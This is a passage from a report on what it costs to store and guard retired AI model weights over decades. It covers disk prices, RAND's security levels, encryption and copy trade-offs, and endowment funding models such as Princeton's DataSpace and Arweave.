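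A disk shortage began in 2025 because AI companies and the cloud services they use needed far more storage than disk makers could supply. The makers had not expanded their factories. In late 2025, contract prices for data-centre disks rose by about 4% in a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *HDD prices spike as AI infrastructure and China's PC push collide*. By January 2026, Seagate had sold all the data-centre capacity it could make that year, according to TrendForce's *Seagate Q3 Guidance Tops Estimates, Nearline HDD Capacity Fully Booked Through 2026* (2026). Waiting times for large disks went from a few weeks to more than a year, according to I-Connect007's *Soaring Inference AI Demand Triggers Severe Nearline HDD Shortages*. By June 2026, disk contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大*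 (2026). GMT8 Press (2026) puts the latest rise at 10%.

The size of the price increase depends heavily on the buyer. Western Digital, which sells mostly to large cloud companies, reported in October 2026 that its average price per TB had risen by 28% in a year. Kannisto (2026), the head of a small cloud provider, writes in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing* that large disks had more than tripled in price over the past year. At the 13% rate, a 28% increase cancels nearly two years of falling prices, and a tripling cancels about eight. Universities and non-profit archives are among the buyers facing the steeper increases. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reports that the Internet Archive and Wikimedia have had trouble finding disks or have had to pay extremely high prices.

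Flash memory prices have risen even faster. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 4Q25* (2025) recorded an increase of more than 20% in one quarter, and Kannisto reports rises of up to fivefold over a year. This matters little for an archive, since flash already cost more than four times as much as disk. There is less evidence about tape. The newest cartridges cost about twice as much per TB as earlier generations, and shipped tape capacity was 57% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to StorageReview's *LTO Tape Shipments Up 57% in Q1 2026*. Only two companies make the cartridges, so tape prices could also rise suddenly. One of them, Fujifilm, raised the price of older generations by 40% before the disk shortage began, according to TechRadar's *One of the largest tape vendors in the world announced shocking price*.

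The big cloud archives did not raise their list prices when disks became more expensive. Backblaze and Storadera did, but by only 16% and 14%. Cloud prices are slow to follow disk prices, which kept customers from benefiting when disks became cheaper but has so far protected them from the increases. A developer with its own disks would have been more exposed if they had been due for replacement in 2026. Three copies of the 84 PB would have cost $3.8 million at the average 2025 price, but would cost about $4.8 million after a 28% rise and over $11 million if the price tripled. In simulations by Rosenthal and colleagues, a temporary price spike also did the most damage when it coincided with a scheduled replacement.

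Drive prices are likely to rise further in the short run. Western Digital's finance chief expects room for increases over the next three or four quarters, and the company is not adding capacity to make more drives. At the end of November, Seagate's finance chief said the gap between supply and demand was still widening, according to MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*. Both executives have an interest in sounding confident to investors. Toshiba, the third manufacturer, plans to double its capacity for data-centre disks by fiscal 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*, which should ease the shortage a little. A developer planning an archive now would be wise to budget for flat prices over the first several years. The more slowly prices fall, the more money the developer will need to set aside at the start.

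### Whether the usual rule of thumb fits sealed weights

Storage accounts for a third of the lifetime cost of material in a digital archive, according to a rule of thumb that Rosenthal bases on experience. Taking the material in accounts for half, and giving people access to it accounts for a sixth. Libraries spend so much on intake because they have to select material, get permission to keep it, describe it and deal with many different file formats.

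A developer has almost none of these problems, since it made the files and already has the right to keep them. It still has to record which software the model needs, copy everything, and test that someone can restore the model from the archive and run it. This work depends little on the number of bytes, so the rule can underestimate its cost for small archives and overestimate it for large ones. Storing three copies of one model's final weights for thirty years costs about $2,200 at a constant price, and the rule adds $3,200 for taking them in. A few days of an engineer's time could easily cost more. For the same model with 100 resumable checkpoints, storage costs about $1.5 million and the rule adds almost $2.3 million for taking them in, which seems far too much for a mostly automatic process.

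Access costs are even harder to estimate because they depend on how much the model is used. If nobody ever opens the archive, access costs nothing. Retrieving 2 TB from AWS costs about $5 at the lowest rate, but running the model takes a group of expensive processors. Sixteen of them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost over $1,100 a day, more than storing all three copies for fifteen years. At that rate, bringing a model back for a short study would be affordable, but offering it to researchers all year would cost about $420,000.

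The rule also has no separate term for guarding against theft. Most libraries hardly need one, since they keep their collections for people to read, but security could easily be the largest cost for a developer with secret weights.

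## What it costs to guard the archive

Guarding the archive could easily cost hundreds of times as much as storing the final weights in it. If the example developer pays eight staff across two sites $250,000 each, it spends $2 million a year before rent. Storing three copies of all sixty sets of final weights costs about $4,300 a year. The staffing and salaries are assumptions, as are most of the guarding costs below.

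Storage costs rise with the number of bytes and copies, but guarding costs depend on the number of sites, how many people have to work at them and how skilled an attacker the developer plans for. The number of bytes hardly affects guarding costs, because all sixty sets of final weights fit on four tape cartridges and a guard costs the same for four cartridges as for four hundred. Wages also tend to rise, whereas storage has mostly become cheaper. If pay rises 1% a year faster than inflation, the $2 million becomes about $2.7 million by the thirtieth year.

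### RAND's five security levels

Much of the recent work on protecting weights uses five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which the research organisation RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing more than thirty experts. The defences at each level should usually stop a particular class of attacker, which RAND defines by the people, time and money the attacker could put into a single operation.

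| Level | Attackers | Effort on one operation | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | – |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 |
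| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 8 |

Independent layers are defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encryption, controlled access and prompt software updates, and a standard cloud data centre is physically secure enough for them. SL3 is the first level that includes defences against insiders. The company keeps the weights in a few central places on dedicated machines, allows at most 20 people to make copies, and screens everyone with access every six months. At SL4, the machines are physically separate from the outside world except for a few narrow connections, and even two people together cannot get in without further approval. At SL5, the weights are on a completely isolated network and nobody has unsupervised access.

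RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level (SL) to the next. Under its staffing requirements, the security team may be a single person at SL1, but at SL2 qualified people must be on call at all hours. SL3 requires at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At $250,000 per person, two dozen people would cost $6 million a year, and a developer with 5,000 employees would need 250 people, at $62.5 million a year. But these teams protect the whole company, and a developer with models in service would need them even if it kept no retired ones.

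Costs for the top two levels are harder to estimate because the experts disagreed about what those levels should include. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. There is also little experience to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one case in which one of the best models of its time leaked.

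### Why an offline archive is easier to defend

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Much of the difficulty comes from protecting models while people use them. A model in service must be connected to its customers, and RAND thought that no company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. An archive doesn't need that connection. The strictest measures are also controversial because they slow researchers down, but hardly any work happens in a dormant archive. Some experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which would be difficult for a busy laboratory but easy for an archive with eight staff.

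The largest published estimate for SL5 is a poor guide to the cost of an archive. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. The estimate is for government-owned data centres that could make full use of the newest AI systems. An archive would not need the processors, or most of the power and cooling, until someone wanted to run one of the models.

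Some of the other requirements would still apply. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, call for rooms that meet much of the US government's standard for handling sensitive intelligence, five tiers of staff vetting, and two people present in the most secure areas. They also call for security features in AI chips that take years to develop, but these wouldn't be needed for a store of tapes, which has no such chips. They warn that developers have to plan the buildings years ahead, and they are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's help. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, recommends a small pilot to test whether advanced security for models in use is feasible and what it would cost, which suggests that these costs are still uncertain.

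The archive's contents affect how well the developer has to guard it. Weights are discrete files that a company can put in one place. Code, logs and documentation include know-how about building better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider this know-how much harder to contain because it also exists in messages, on laptops and in people's heads. Locking up a copy of the code does little to protect techniques that hundreds of employees still use. But an archive with everything in one place would save a thief a lot of work, so it may make sense to store the code, logs and documentation separately from the weights.

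### What the developer pays for each year

The archive needs guarded premises. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees, so keeping one guard at each of two sites takes about ten. The eight staff in the example run the archive and could not also guard it. There are four at each site so that two can be present whenever someone opens the archive, even when a colleague is ill or on holiday. The $2 million therefore excludes guards, who would have to be provided by somebody else, such as the developer's main security operation.

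Vetting is a recurring cost too, since RAND's SL3 calls for new screening twice a year. Thiergart and colleagues add continuing monitoring and restrictions on what people with access can do after they leave.

The developer also has to look after the encryption keys. Anyone who has both an encrypted copy and its key has the model, and if the key is lost, every copy becomes useless. Over thirty years most of the people who hold keys will leave or retire, so they need successors and a tested way to hand over. The encryption may also need renewing as methods of breaking it improve. Renewal is risky because it brings the keys and the data together, and it doesn't protect copies that a thief has already taken under the old encryption.

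Integrity checks, which look for damaged files, are cheap for a small archive. One tape drive can read 120 TB in about three and a half days at an assumed 400 megabytes a second. Staff can run the check inside the vault and send out only the result. Integrity checks and re-encryption are among the few protective tasks that grow with the amount of data. A single drive would take almost seven years to read the full 84 PB of checkpoints, so checking one copy every year would keep seven drives busy.

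Outside experts should test the defences periodically. RAND requires an external review starting at SL2, and at SL3 it calls for an elite team with substantial funding, access to the design and employee credentials. Finally, someone has to supervise visitors. If a researcher needs to copy a model out of the vault, having two staff members supervise for a day costs about $2,300 in salary, far more than a cloud archive charges for retrieval.

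### Average and marginal cost

Dividing $2 million among sixty models gives about $33,000 a year for each, more than 400 times the $72 for storing three copies of its final weights. This average depends almost entirely on how many models share the bill. With *n* models in the archive, it is

$2,000,000/*n* + $72.

At the end of the first year, when the archive holds only six models, the average cost per model is about $333,000. If the archive ever held 600 models, the average would be about $3,400.

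Adding one more model costs only $72 a year, plus the work of taking it in. Deleting one of the sixty saves the same $72 and spreads the $2 million over fifty-nine models, at about $33,900 each. Dividing the security budget by the number of models therefore overstates what the developer could save by deleting some of them. To save a substantial amount, it would have to close a site, employ fewer people, accept weaker protection or give up the whole archive.

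The main exception is a model that needs much better protection than the rest. Suppose fifty-nine of the models could be guarded for $500,000 a year, but one is dangerous enough to require the full $2 million. If all sixty share a vault, that one model adds $1.5 million a year. Moving it to an existing, more secure facility, or deleting it, would save far more than deleting any of the others. The budget can therefore depend more on how much protection an old model needs than on how many models there are.

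Storage becomes a large part of the bill only if the developer keeps many checkpoints. At $12 per terabyte a year, three copies would cost as much as the eight staff once the archive reached about 56 PB. A developer with the full 84 PB could save a significant amount by deleting some checkpoints.

### How many copies to keep

Extra copies protect against loss but give thieves more places to try. Suppose each copy is at its own site and over ten years has a 5% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, whatever happens to the others. With *n* copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.05ⁿ and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With two copies, the risk of losing both is 0.25% and the risk of theft is about 2%. With three, the risks are about 0.01% and 3%.

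On these numbers, the second copy is worthwhile unless theft would be almost five times as bad as loss. The third is worthwhile only if loss would be more than four times as bad as theft. A developer that mainly wants to keep its models for historians might therefore keep three copies, while one that worries about misuse might keep only two.

Real copies are not independent in this way. A mistaken order to delete everything, a lost key or a bankruptcy could destroy them all at once. The sites are also unlikely to be equally secure, and thieves will look for the weakest. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around otherwise good defences. At SL3 it therefore recommends keeping weights in only a few centrally managed locations, with several people approving each new full copy. The example developer could keep its three copies at two sites, with two of them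 in the same vault. The second copy in that vault would protect against a damaged tape without giving thieves another site to target.

Encryption makes the trade-off easier, because a thief who steals an encrypted copy still needs the key. The developer can then keep more copies and worry mainly about the key, which is only 32 bytes for 256-bit encryption. The developer can also split the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it but two learn nothing about it. If each share has the same 5% chance of loss and 1% chance of theft, the chance of losing the key is about 0.12% and the chance that a thief gets enough shares is about 0.001%. Both are lower than with two complete copies of the key.

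Where the copies are kept still matters when they are encrypted. RAND wants weights encrypted from SL1 onwards, but at SL3 it also wants them on machines that the company does not share with other customers, and it doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4. The cheapest cloud archives are therefore suitable only for the lower levels. This has little effect on the storage bill, since tapes for three copies of all sixty sets of final weights would cost about $3,600. SL5 also rules out any alternative way of retrieving a lost key. That makes sense for a secret that its owner would rather lose than leak, but it is a serious risk for an archive that has to last for decades.

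### Sharing the security of a live business

An archive inside a working AI company can use guards, alarms, a security team and auditors that the company already pays for. If the company closes, whoever takes over the archive has to pay for all of these or find another host. The next table compares the two situations for SL3, using an assumed cost of $100,000 a year per guard. The smaller figures are rough guesses that a developer could replace with quotes from secure-vaulting companies and security contractors.

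| Cost line | Extra cost inside a live business | Cost on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Eight archive staff | $2 million | $2 million |
| Sixteen more security staff, to reach RAND's minimum of two dozen | none | $4 million |
| Ten guards | none | $1 million |
| Secure rooms, power and alarms | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Outside audits and testing | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Keys and renewal of encryption | $100,000 | $100,000 |
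| Staff screening | none | $100,000 |
| Equipment for integrity checks | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$2.3 million** | **$8 million** |

The yearly cost per model more than triples, from about $38,000 to $133,000, although the archive contains the same tapes. Security staffing is the largest cost and the least certain. RAND set its minimum for companies that develop and serve models, and a vault with no customers and no internet connection may not need two dozen security staff. Without the extra sixteen people, the total would be $4 million, still well above the cost inside the company.

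The increase would also come at a bad time, because a failing company has little money to hand over with its archive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that a developer commit to having others take over guarding the weights if it closes, until the weights are safe to release. A successor that already has secure premises, such as another AI developer or a national laboratory, could probably do this for much less than a new organisation.

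### Whether retention is "low-cost"

Whether Anthropic was right to call preserving weights "low-cost" depends on the security level and on who is paying. The next table gives rough yearly costs for guarding the example developer's sixty models, excluding storage. The SL1 figures are based on a tenth of one person's time if the company keeps the archive, or one full-time person if the archive is independent. The SL2 figures are based on one person at the company, or three people and $250,000 for outside help at an independent archive. The SL4 figures double every SL3 cost and are little more than guesses.

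| Level | Inside a live business | On its own | Per model, on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | $25,000 | $250,000 | $4,200 |
| SL2 | $250,000 | $1 million | $17,000 |
| SL3 | $2.3 million | $8 million | $133,000 |
| SL4 | $4.6 million | $16 million | $267,000 |
| SL5 | no sound basis for an estimate | no sound basis for an estimate | – |

For a developer that is still in business, "low-cost" seems fair up to SL4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the example developer spends $200 million on each of six models a year, even $4.6 million is only about 0.4% of its development budget. The term is much less accurate for a library, university or charity that inherits the archive. It might be able to afford SL1 or even SL2, but $8 million a year for SL3 would be a major commitment, with no revenue from the models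 to pay for it.

At SL5, the cheapest option may be to keep the archive in a facility that someone else builds for another purpose. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot facilities for running models securely, and suggests that these could also house models in an emergency, if they turn out after training to need the highest protection. An archive would take up very little space in one of them. But it would again depend on a host, and guarding it would be cheap only while the government kept the facility open.

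## How large an endowment would have to be

An endowment is a sum that an archive's owner sets aside once and invests, so that the money and its returns cover the archive's costs indefinitely. The example developer would need about $103 million to pay its eight archive staff forever, even if it kept only sixty sets of final weights. Storing three copies of those weights would add less than $150,000. Storing three copies of the full 84 PB of checkpoints would require between $17 million and $104 million, depending mainly on how fast storage gets cheaper. All of these figures are calculated on the assumption that the fund earns 3% a year after inflation and fees.

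### Present value and the endowment multiple

The present value of a future bill is the amount that, invested today, would grow to equal the bill by its due date. At a return of 3% a year, a $1,000 bill has a present value of $744 if it is due in ten years and $228 if it is due in fifty.

The endowment has to equal the present values of all the archive's future bills added together. Suppose the owner pays each bill at the start of the year and the first one is *C*. If the cost falls by a fraction *k* each year, the bill after *t* years is *C*(1 − *k*)ᵗ. If the fund earns a real return of *r*, the present value of that bill is

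*C* × ((1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*))ᵗ.

Each year's present value is therefore the previous year's multiplied by (1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*). As long as this fraction is less than one, the endless series adds up to a finite sum:

*C* × (1 + *r*)/(*r* + *k*).

The part after *C* is the endowment multiple, which is the endowment needed divided by the first year's cost. With a 3% return and flat costs, the multiple is 34.3. A fund of $34.33 can pay a bill of $1, earn 3% on the remaining $33.33, and be back at $34.33 for the next bill. If the cost rises by 1% a year, *k* is −1% and the multiple is 51.5. A fund of $51.50 has $50.50 left after the first payment, which grows to $52.02 by the next one. The fund has then grown by 1%, the same as the bill.

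| Yearly change in cost | Multiple at a 1% return | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 15% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Falls 5% | 16.8 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Falls 3% | 25.3 | 17.2 | 13.1 |
| Flat | 101 | 34.3 | 21 |
| Rises 1% | no sum is enough | 51.5 | 26.3 |

The return on the fund hardly affects how large the endowment must be if costs fall quickly, but it matters a great deal if costs are flat or rising. A fund whose annual rate of return is no higher than the rate at which costs rise will eventually run out, however large it is.

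How long the promise lasts also matters much more when costs rise than when they fall. If costs fall by 15% a year, the first thirty years account for 99.7% of the endowment, so a permanent endowment is barely larger than one that lasts thirty years. If costs rise by 1% a year, the first thirty years account for only 44%. The example developer could therefore pay its archive staff for thirty years with about $46 million, less than half of what it would need to pay them permanently.

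### Falling storage prices do not pay for guards

Covering the $3 million yearly bill for the full set of checkpoints would take an endowment of about $17 million if prices fall by 15% a year, $39 million if they fall by 5% and $104 million if they stay flat. A fall of 15% a year is a little optimistic even for a developer that owns its disks, since disk prices fell by 13% a year between 2012 and 2025 and then rose. If prices stay flat for five years and then fall by 13% a year again, the endowment would have to be about $30 million. A developer that rents from a cloud archive might do better to assume a fall of 3% a year, since list prices have fallen little except through inflation. It would then need about $52 million.

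Funding the eight archive staff, who cost $2 million a year, would take an endowment of $103 million if their pay rises 1% a year faster than inflation. Cheaper storage wouldn't reduce that amount. If the developer keeps only final weights, a 15% yearly fall in storage prices would reduce the total endowment by about $124,000 compared with flat prices, or roughly 0.1% of the amount needed for staff.

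Applying one rate to the whole bill could therefore be a serious mistake. Suppose the developer keeps all the checkpoints, adds the storage and staff costs together, and assumes the total of $5 million will fall by 15% a year. It would set aside about $29 million. But if only the storage cost fell and wages kept rising, the fund would run out in its ninth year.

Evidence from scientific archives also suggests treating staff as a largely fixed cost. *DMP Planning for Big Science Projects* (Bicarregui, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a guide for British research projects, reports that staff costs dominate hardware costs and depend only weakly on an archive's size. It describes two astronomy archives of around 100 TB each, close to the size of the example's final weights. Both needed three to six staff-years of work every year for maintenance and support, though they had active users to look after.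 The guide also gives NASA's formula for estimating the cost of preparing planetary data for its archive, in which cost rises with the logarithm of the volume. By that formula, preparing 84 PB would cost only about a third more than preparing 120 TB, although it is 700 times as much data.

The endowment also depends on whether the archive can rely on a company's existing security. The SL3 budget for the archive was $2.3 million a year inside an operating business and $8 million a year on its own. If these costs rise by 1% a year, the endowments would have to be $118 million and $412 million. If the developer set up the smaller fund and closed soon afterward, the money would run out less than eighteen years after the closure.

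### The 2012 simulations

The formula assumes that returns and price falls never vary. In their 2012 paper, Rosenthal and colleagues let returns vary. Their long-term model follows one unit of data for a hundred years as its owner moves it to new media. The endowment pays for buying and running the media and for copying the data across. The owner replaces media after four years, or earlier if newer media are cheaper by enough to justify the move. The rest of the fund earns interest at rates modelled on twenty years of inflation-protected US Treasury bonds.

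DSHR's Blog's *Storage Will Be A Lot Less Free Than It Used To Be* (2012), the text of David Rosenthal's talk about the paper, describes a typical run in which storage costs fell by 25% a year and the researchers tried endowments from four to seven times the initial purchase cost. For each size, they simulated 100 different hundred-year histories and counted how many ran out of money. Small endowments always failed and large ones always lasted, but the change took place within a band only about 10% wide, so even a fund slightly below the critical size was almost certain to fail.

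The band is narrow because a 25% annual fall in storage costs matters far more than variations in interest rates. When costs fall more slowly, interest rates matter more and the band is wider, so an owner can't rely on a small safety margin.

The researchers repeated the runs for annual cost declines of 5% to 45% and plotted the endowment needed for a 98% chance of lasting a century. At the fast rates of earlier decades, the curve was fairly flat, so a wrong forecast made little difference. At low rates, the required endowment rose steeply as the decline slowed. The simple formula gives a similar curve. With a 3% return, slowing the decline from 30% to 25% a year raises the multiple from 3.1 to 3.7, while slowing it from 10% to 5% raises it from 7.9 to 12.9. Since 2012, disk prices have fallen at rates close to the steep part of the curve, where forecasting errors are most expensive.

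The paper's multiples are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because they are multiples of the initial cost of media that last four years, not of one year's bill. A rough conversion gives similar results. At a 25% yearly fall in prices and a 3% return, buying new media every four years forever costs about 1.4 times the first purchase. Media account for about a third of the total cost of storage, according to Rosenthal's talk, so the full endowment would be about 4.2 times the initial media cost, near the bottom of the range the researchers tested.

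In another set of runs, the price of media doubled for one year before resuming its fall. This had little effect on the endowment needed if prices were otherwise falling quickly, but a large effect if they were falling slowly. For example, the doubling might come in the fourth year, just as the owner has to replace all its disks. A fund earning a 3% return would then need an extra 72% of what the first set of disks cost if prices otherwise fall by 5% a year, but only 21% if they fall by 30%. A doubling is plausible, since small buyers' disk prices more than tripled in the year to late 2026.

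Rosenthal and colleagues called these models prototypes and warned that nobody should rely on the results, because they had not validated the models against real-world data. They were particularly sceptical of the absolute size of the endowments, which can change greatly with a different model of interest rates. They had more confidence in comparisons between runs that used the same interest rates, and their endowments were also similar to those of other models. The simulations cover only storage. *Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage*, a poster on the same research, adds that the model has just one copy of the data and assumes that the owner can use another site to recover anything lost. The shape of the curve is therefore more useful to a developer than any particular number on it.

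### Why a single constant return is misleading

The usual way to calculate present value is to apply one rate of return to every future year. Rosenthal and colleagues criticised this on practical and theoretical grounds. The practical criticism comes from Haldane and Davies of the Bank of England, who found that investors tend to choose rates that are too high. Such rates make long-term projects look less worthwhile than they are, and they make an endowment look sufficient when it is too small.

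The economists Farmer and Geanakoplos criticize the constant rate on theoretical grounds, for averaging out periods of very high and very low returns. This matters because the required endowment rises more and more steeply as the return falls. Suppose costs are flat and the return is equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever. The average return of 3% gives an endowment of 34.3 times the yearly cost. But the fund would need 101 times the yearly cost at 1% and 21 times at 5%, an average of 61. If the owner set aside 34.3 times the yearly cost and the return turned out to be 1%, the money would run out in the 42nd year.

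Real returns fluctuate and are unlikely to stay at either extreme permanently, so this example exaggerates the problem. But the order of good and bad years still matters. If the $104 million fund for storing all the checkpoints at flat prices earned nothing for ten years, the yearly payments would reduce it to about $74 million. Even if it then earned 3% every year, it would run out in the 52nd year, because much of the money that should have earned those returns would already have been spent.

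Rosenthal and colleagues therefore simulated many histories with varying rates and looked at how often the fund survived. A developer could do the same for guarding by adding uncertain wages to the simulation. It would then have to decide what chance of failure to accept, which the formula leaves out.

### Princeton's pay-once storage

Princeton University tried an endowment for research data in 2010. Researchers usually have grants that last only a few years, so Goldstein and Ratliff (2010), in *DataSpace*, proposed that they pay once, when they deposit a file, and that the university then store it indefinitely. They assumed that storage prices would fall by a fraction *D* each year and that the university would replace its disks every *R* years. The total cost is then the price of the first disks multiplied by

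1/(1 − (1 − *D*)ᴿ).

If disks cost $1.81 per gigabyte, their price falls by 20% a year and they are replaced every four years, this comes to $3.07 per gigabyte. Tape backups add $2.40, based on an estimated cost of 24 cents per gigabyte a year, which Goldstein and Ratliff assumed would fall by 10% a year. Princeton rounded the total of $5.47 up to a charge of $6 per gigabyte.

Leaving out any return on the money makes the calculation more cautious. The assumed 20% annual fall in disk prices was less cautious, although the paper describes it as conservative. Princeton's own purchases showed falls of only 16% and 17% a year for two kinds of disk, but switching to newer technologies was expected to bring extra savings. At the rates at which disk and tape prices actually fell between 2012 and 2025, the same method gives about $5.95 per gigabyte. If prices had followed those trends from the start,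 the $6 charge would have just covered media, even without interest.

The charge did not cover staff or buildings. Goldstein and Ratliff argued that the cost of these per gigabyte also falls, because an administrator might earn twice as much as twenty-five years earlier but look after a hundred times as much data. They still thought the university should pay for staff and buildings out of grant overheads or central funds. The argument about falling costs applies to an administrator in a growing repository but not to people guarding a fixed collection.

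Princeton also avoided most of the cost of guarding the data by making it public. Researchers could keep a deposit private for a few years, but apart from legal exceptions everything was eventually to become open, and the repository was to avoid complicated access controls. A developer with secret weights can use the same formula for storage, but would have to add the cost of guarding the weights, which is the largest expense.

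Princeton still runs a repository that supports long-term archiving, according to the university's *About Princeton's Research Data Repository*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the original one-off payments have covered the costs or how much the university has added from other funds.

Other estimates from around the same time varied widely. Bicarregui and colleagues give Princeton's charge as $3,000 per TB, half the figure in Goldstein and Ratliff's paper. They calculate from Rosenthal's early modelling that storing a petabyte for a century might need an endowment of nearly $30,000 per TB. At the cold-storage price of $12 per TB a year, one copy would now need an endowment of about $412 per TB, even if prices stayed flat. Much of the difference comes from cheaper media and using storage designed for data that is rarely read.

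### Arweave's token endowment

Arweave, a storage network launched in 2018, has an endowment based on much more cautious assumptions about prices. Independent computer owners, called miners, store the data for payment in the network's own cryptocurrency, AR. Users pay once, and part of the payment goes into a shared fund that can pay miners later. In *Arweave*, an early draft of the design, Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues calculated that the cost of storing a gigabyte for an hour had fallen by an average of 30.57% a year over fifty years, but they priced storage well above what that trend implied.

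*Arweave* (Williams, Kedia and colleagues, 2023) describes an endowment in which users pay for storing twenty copies for 200 years at today's cost. If the AR token keeps its value, the fund lasts indefinitely as long as storage costs fall by at least 0.5% a year. The endowment formula gives the same result, because with no return and a 0.5% yearly fall in costs, the multiple is exactly 200. This is a very large safety margin for storage, but it would be less helpful for guards. If the example developer set aside 200 years of its $2 million annual staff bill without investing it, wages rising by 1% a year would use up the money in the 111th year.

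The fund's weak point is that it holds AR, whose price has been extremely unstable. Token Terminal's *Arweave* page gives an all-time high of $89.24, roughly 300 times the low of about $0.30. Miners pay for disks and electricity in ordinary money, so when AR falls, the fund can buy less storage. AR's price also depends on demand for the network, so the fund could lose value just as users and miners leave.

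Arweave's developers have simulated some of this risk. According to an account republished by PermaDAO, the fund would last about 200 years if storage costs never fell and the token held its value. If costs fell by about 2% a year and the token's price changed by up to 30% a year, the fund would last nearly 2,000 years on average. But they assumed that rises and falls in the token's price balance out over time. The simulation doesn't seem to cover a lasting collapse in the price, which is probably the main danger for a small cryptocurrency.

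The results so far cover only eight years, too short to test a 200-year promise. Miners have also not had to depend on the endowment alone. The network pays them first from newly issued tokens and transaction fees, and draws on the endowment only for whatever these don't cover. The new tokens have nearly run out. Blockworks' *Token Transparency Arweave* (2026), a filing whose answers the publisher does not verify, reports about 65.65 million tokens in circulation out of a maximum of 66 million. Fees and the endowment will therefore have to pay for more of the storage.

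Even if the fund works, Arweave is a poor place for secret weights. Miners across the world would hold the files, and the developer could not withdraw them if someone later broke the encryption. The early draft also predicts that the network itself will not last for ever, and that a later system will take over the data once it is small and cheap to keep.

### Old data and new arrivals

In *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model*, a post based on a 2012 seminar talk, King objects to treating endowments like pensions, with new deposits paying for old data as workers pay for the retired. King points out that, unlike pensioners, "old data never dies", so the amount of old data to be paid for keeps growing. Supporters usually reply that old data is much smaller than new data. King accepts this but thinks it isn't enough, because many endowments assume that storage costs will keep falling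 exponentially, which they can't do for ever.

A hypothetical calculation in Rosenthal's 2012 talk illustrates how fast-growing collections can outgrow any realistic budget. Endowing all the data the world produced in 2011, at Amazon's ordinary storage prices, would have taken about $11.4 trillion, or 14% of the world's yearly output. The amount of data was growing by 60% a year and the economy by about 5%, and on those trends the endowment for 2018's data would have been larger than the world economy.

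A developer can avoid the pension problem by making one contribution for each model when it retires, large enough to cover that model's costs forever. The existing archive then stays funded even if the developer stops releasing models. The contribution for storage would be about $2,500 per model for three copies of the final weights at flat prices, or $1.7 million if the developer also kept 100 resumable checkpoints.

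Growth in model size can still make later contributions expensive. If models become 25% larger each year while storage prices fall by 13%, the storage contribution for each new model rises by about 9% a year. But the developer sees that cost when it makes each contribution, and can keep fewer checkpoints if it is too high.

The pension problem can also return if the original estimate was wrong. Goldstein and Ratliff planned to raise the charge for new deposits if prices fell more slowly than expected. That is sensible for the new deposits, but if the increase also has to cover a shortfall on old ones, the archive again depends on newcomers. A developer should therefore compare the fund with its expected costs every few years and, while it still has revenue, add its own money to cover any shortfall for the old models.

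### Dividing the guarding cost among the models

The $2 million for archive staff is a shared cost, so the developer has to decide how much of it each model's contribution should cover. Dividing the $103 million endowment equally among sixty models gives about $1.7 million each. Contributions of that size would leave the fund about 12% short, because the developer has to pay the staff from the first year while most of the contributions arrive later. If six models retire at the start of each year for ten years, the contribution has to be about $1.95 million per model. That is roughly 1% of the $200 million the example developer might spend developing each one.

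The equal split depends on all sixty models arriving. If the developer stopped after five years, it would have contributed for only thirty models, and the fund would run out of money for staff in the fortieth year.

It would be safer to collect the whole guarding endowment early. If the company spread it over only the eighteen models from the first three years, it would have to contribute about $5.9 million for each, and it would have the full fund after three years. For later models, it would pay only for storage and intake. This uneven split should not be unfair, since the same company pays for every model. The safest choice would be to put in the whole $103 million when the archive opens, because most of the cost comes from the decision to have an archive.

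Some models may need much stronger protection than others. In the earlier example, guarding fifty-nine models cost only $500,000 a year, and adding one dangerous model raised the bill to $2 million. A shared endowment of about $26 million would cover the basic protection, and the dangerous model would need another $77 million. The developer should count that $77 million as part of the cost of keeping the dangerous model. If it spread the cost evenly across all sixty models, the dangerous one would appear to cost less than $2 million to guard.

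## How digital archives have paid their way

Most digital archives have to raise money year by year, from fees, grants, donations or the budget of a host university or company. Their experience is the closest available evidence on how an archive of retired models might survive without the company that developed them. The analogy is limited because these archives mostly hold material that people want to read, while retired models' weights would be kept secret.

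### Seven ways to pay

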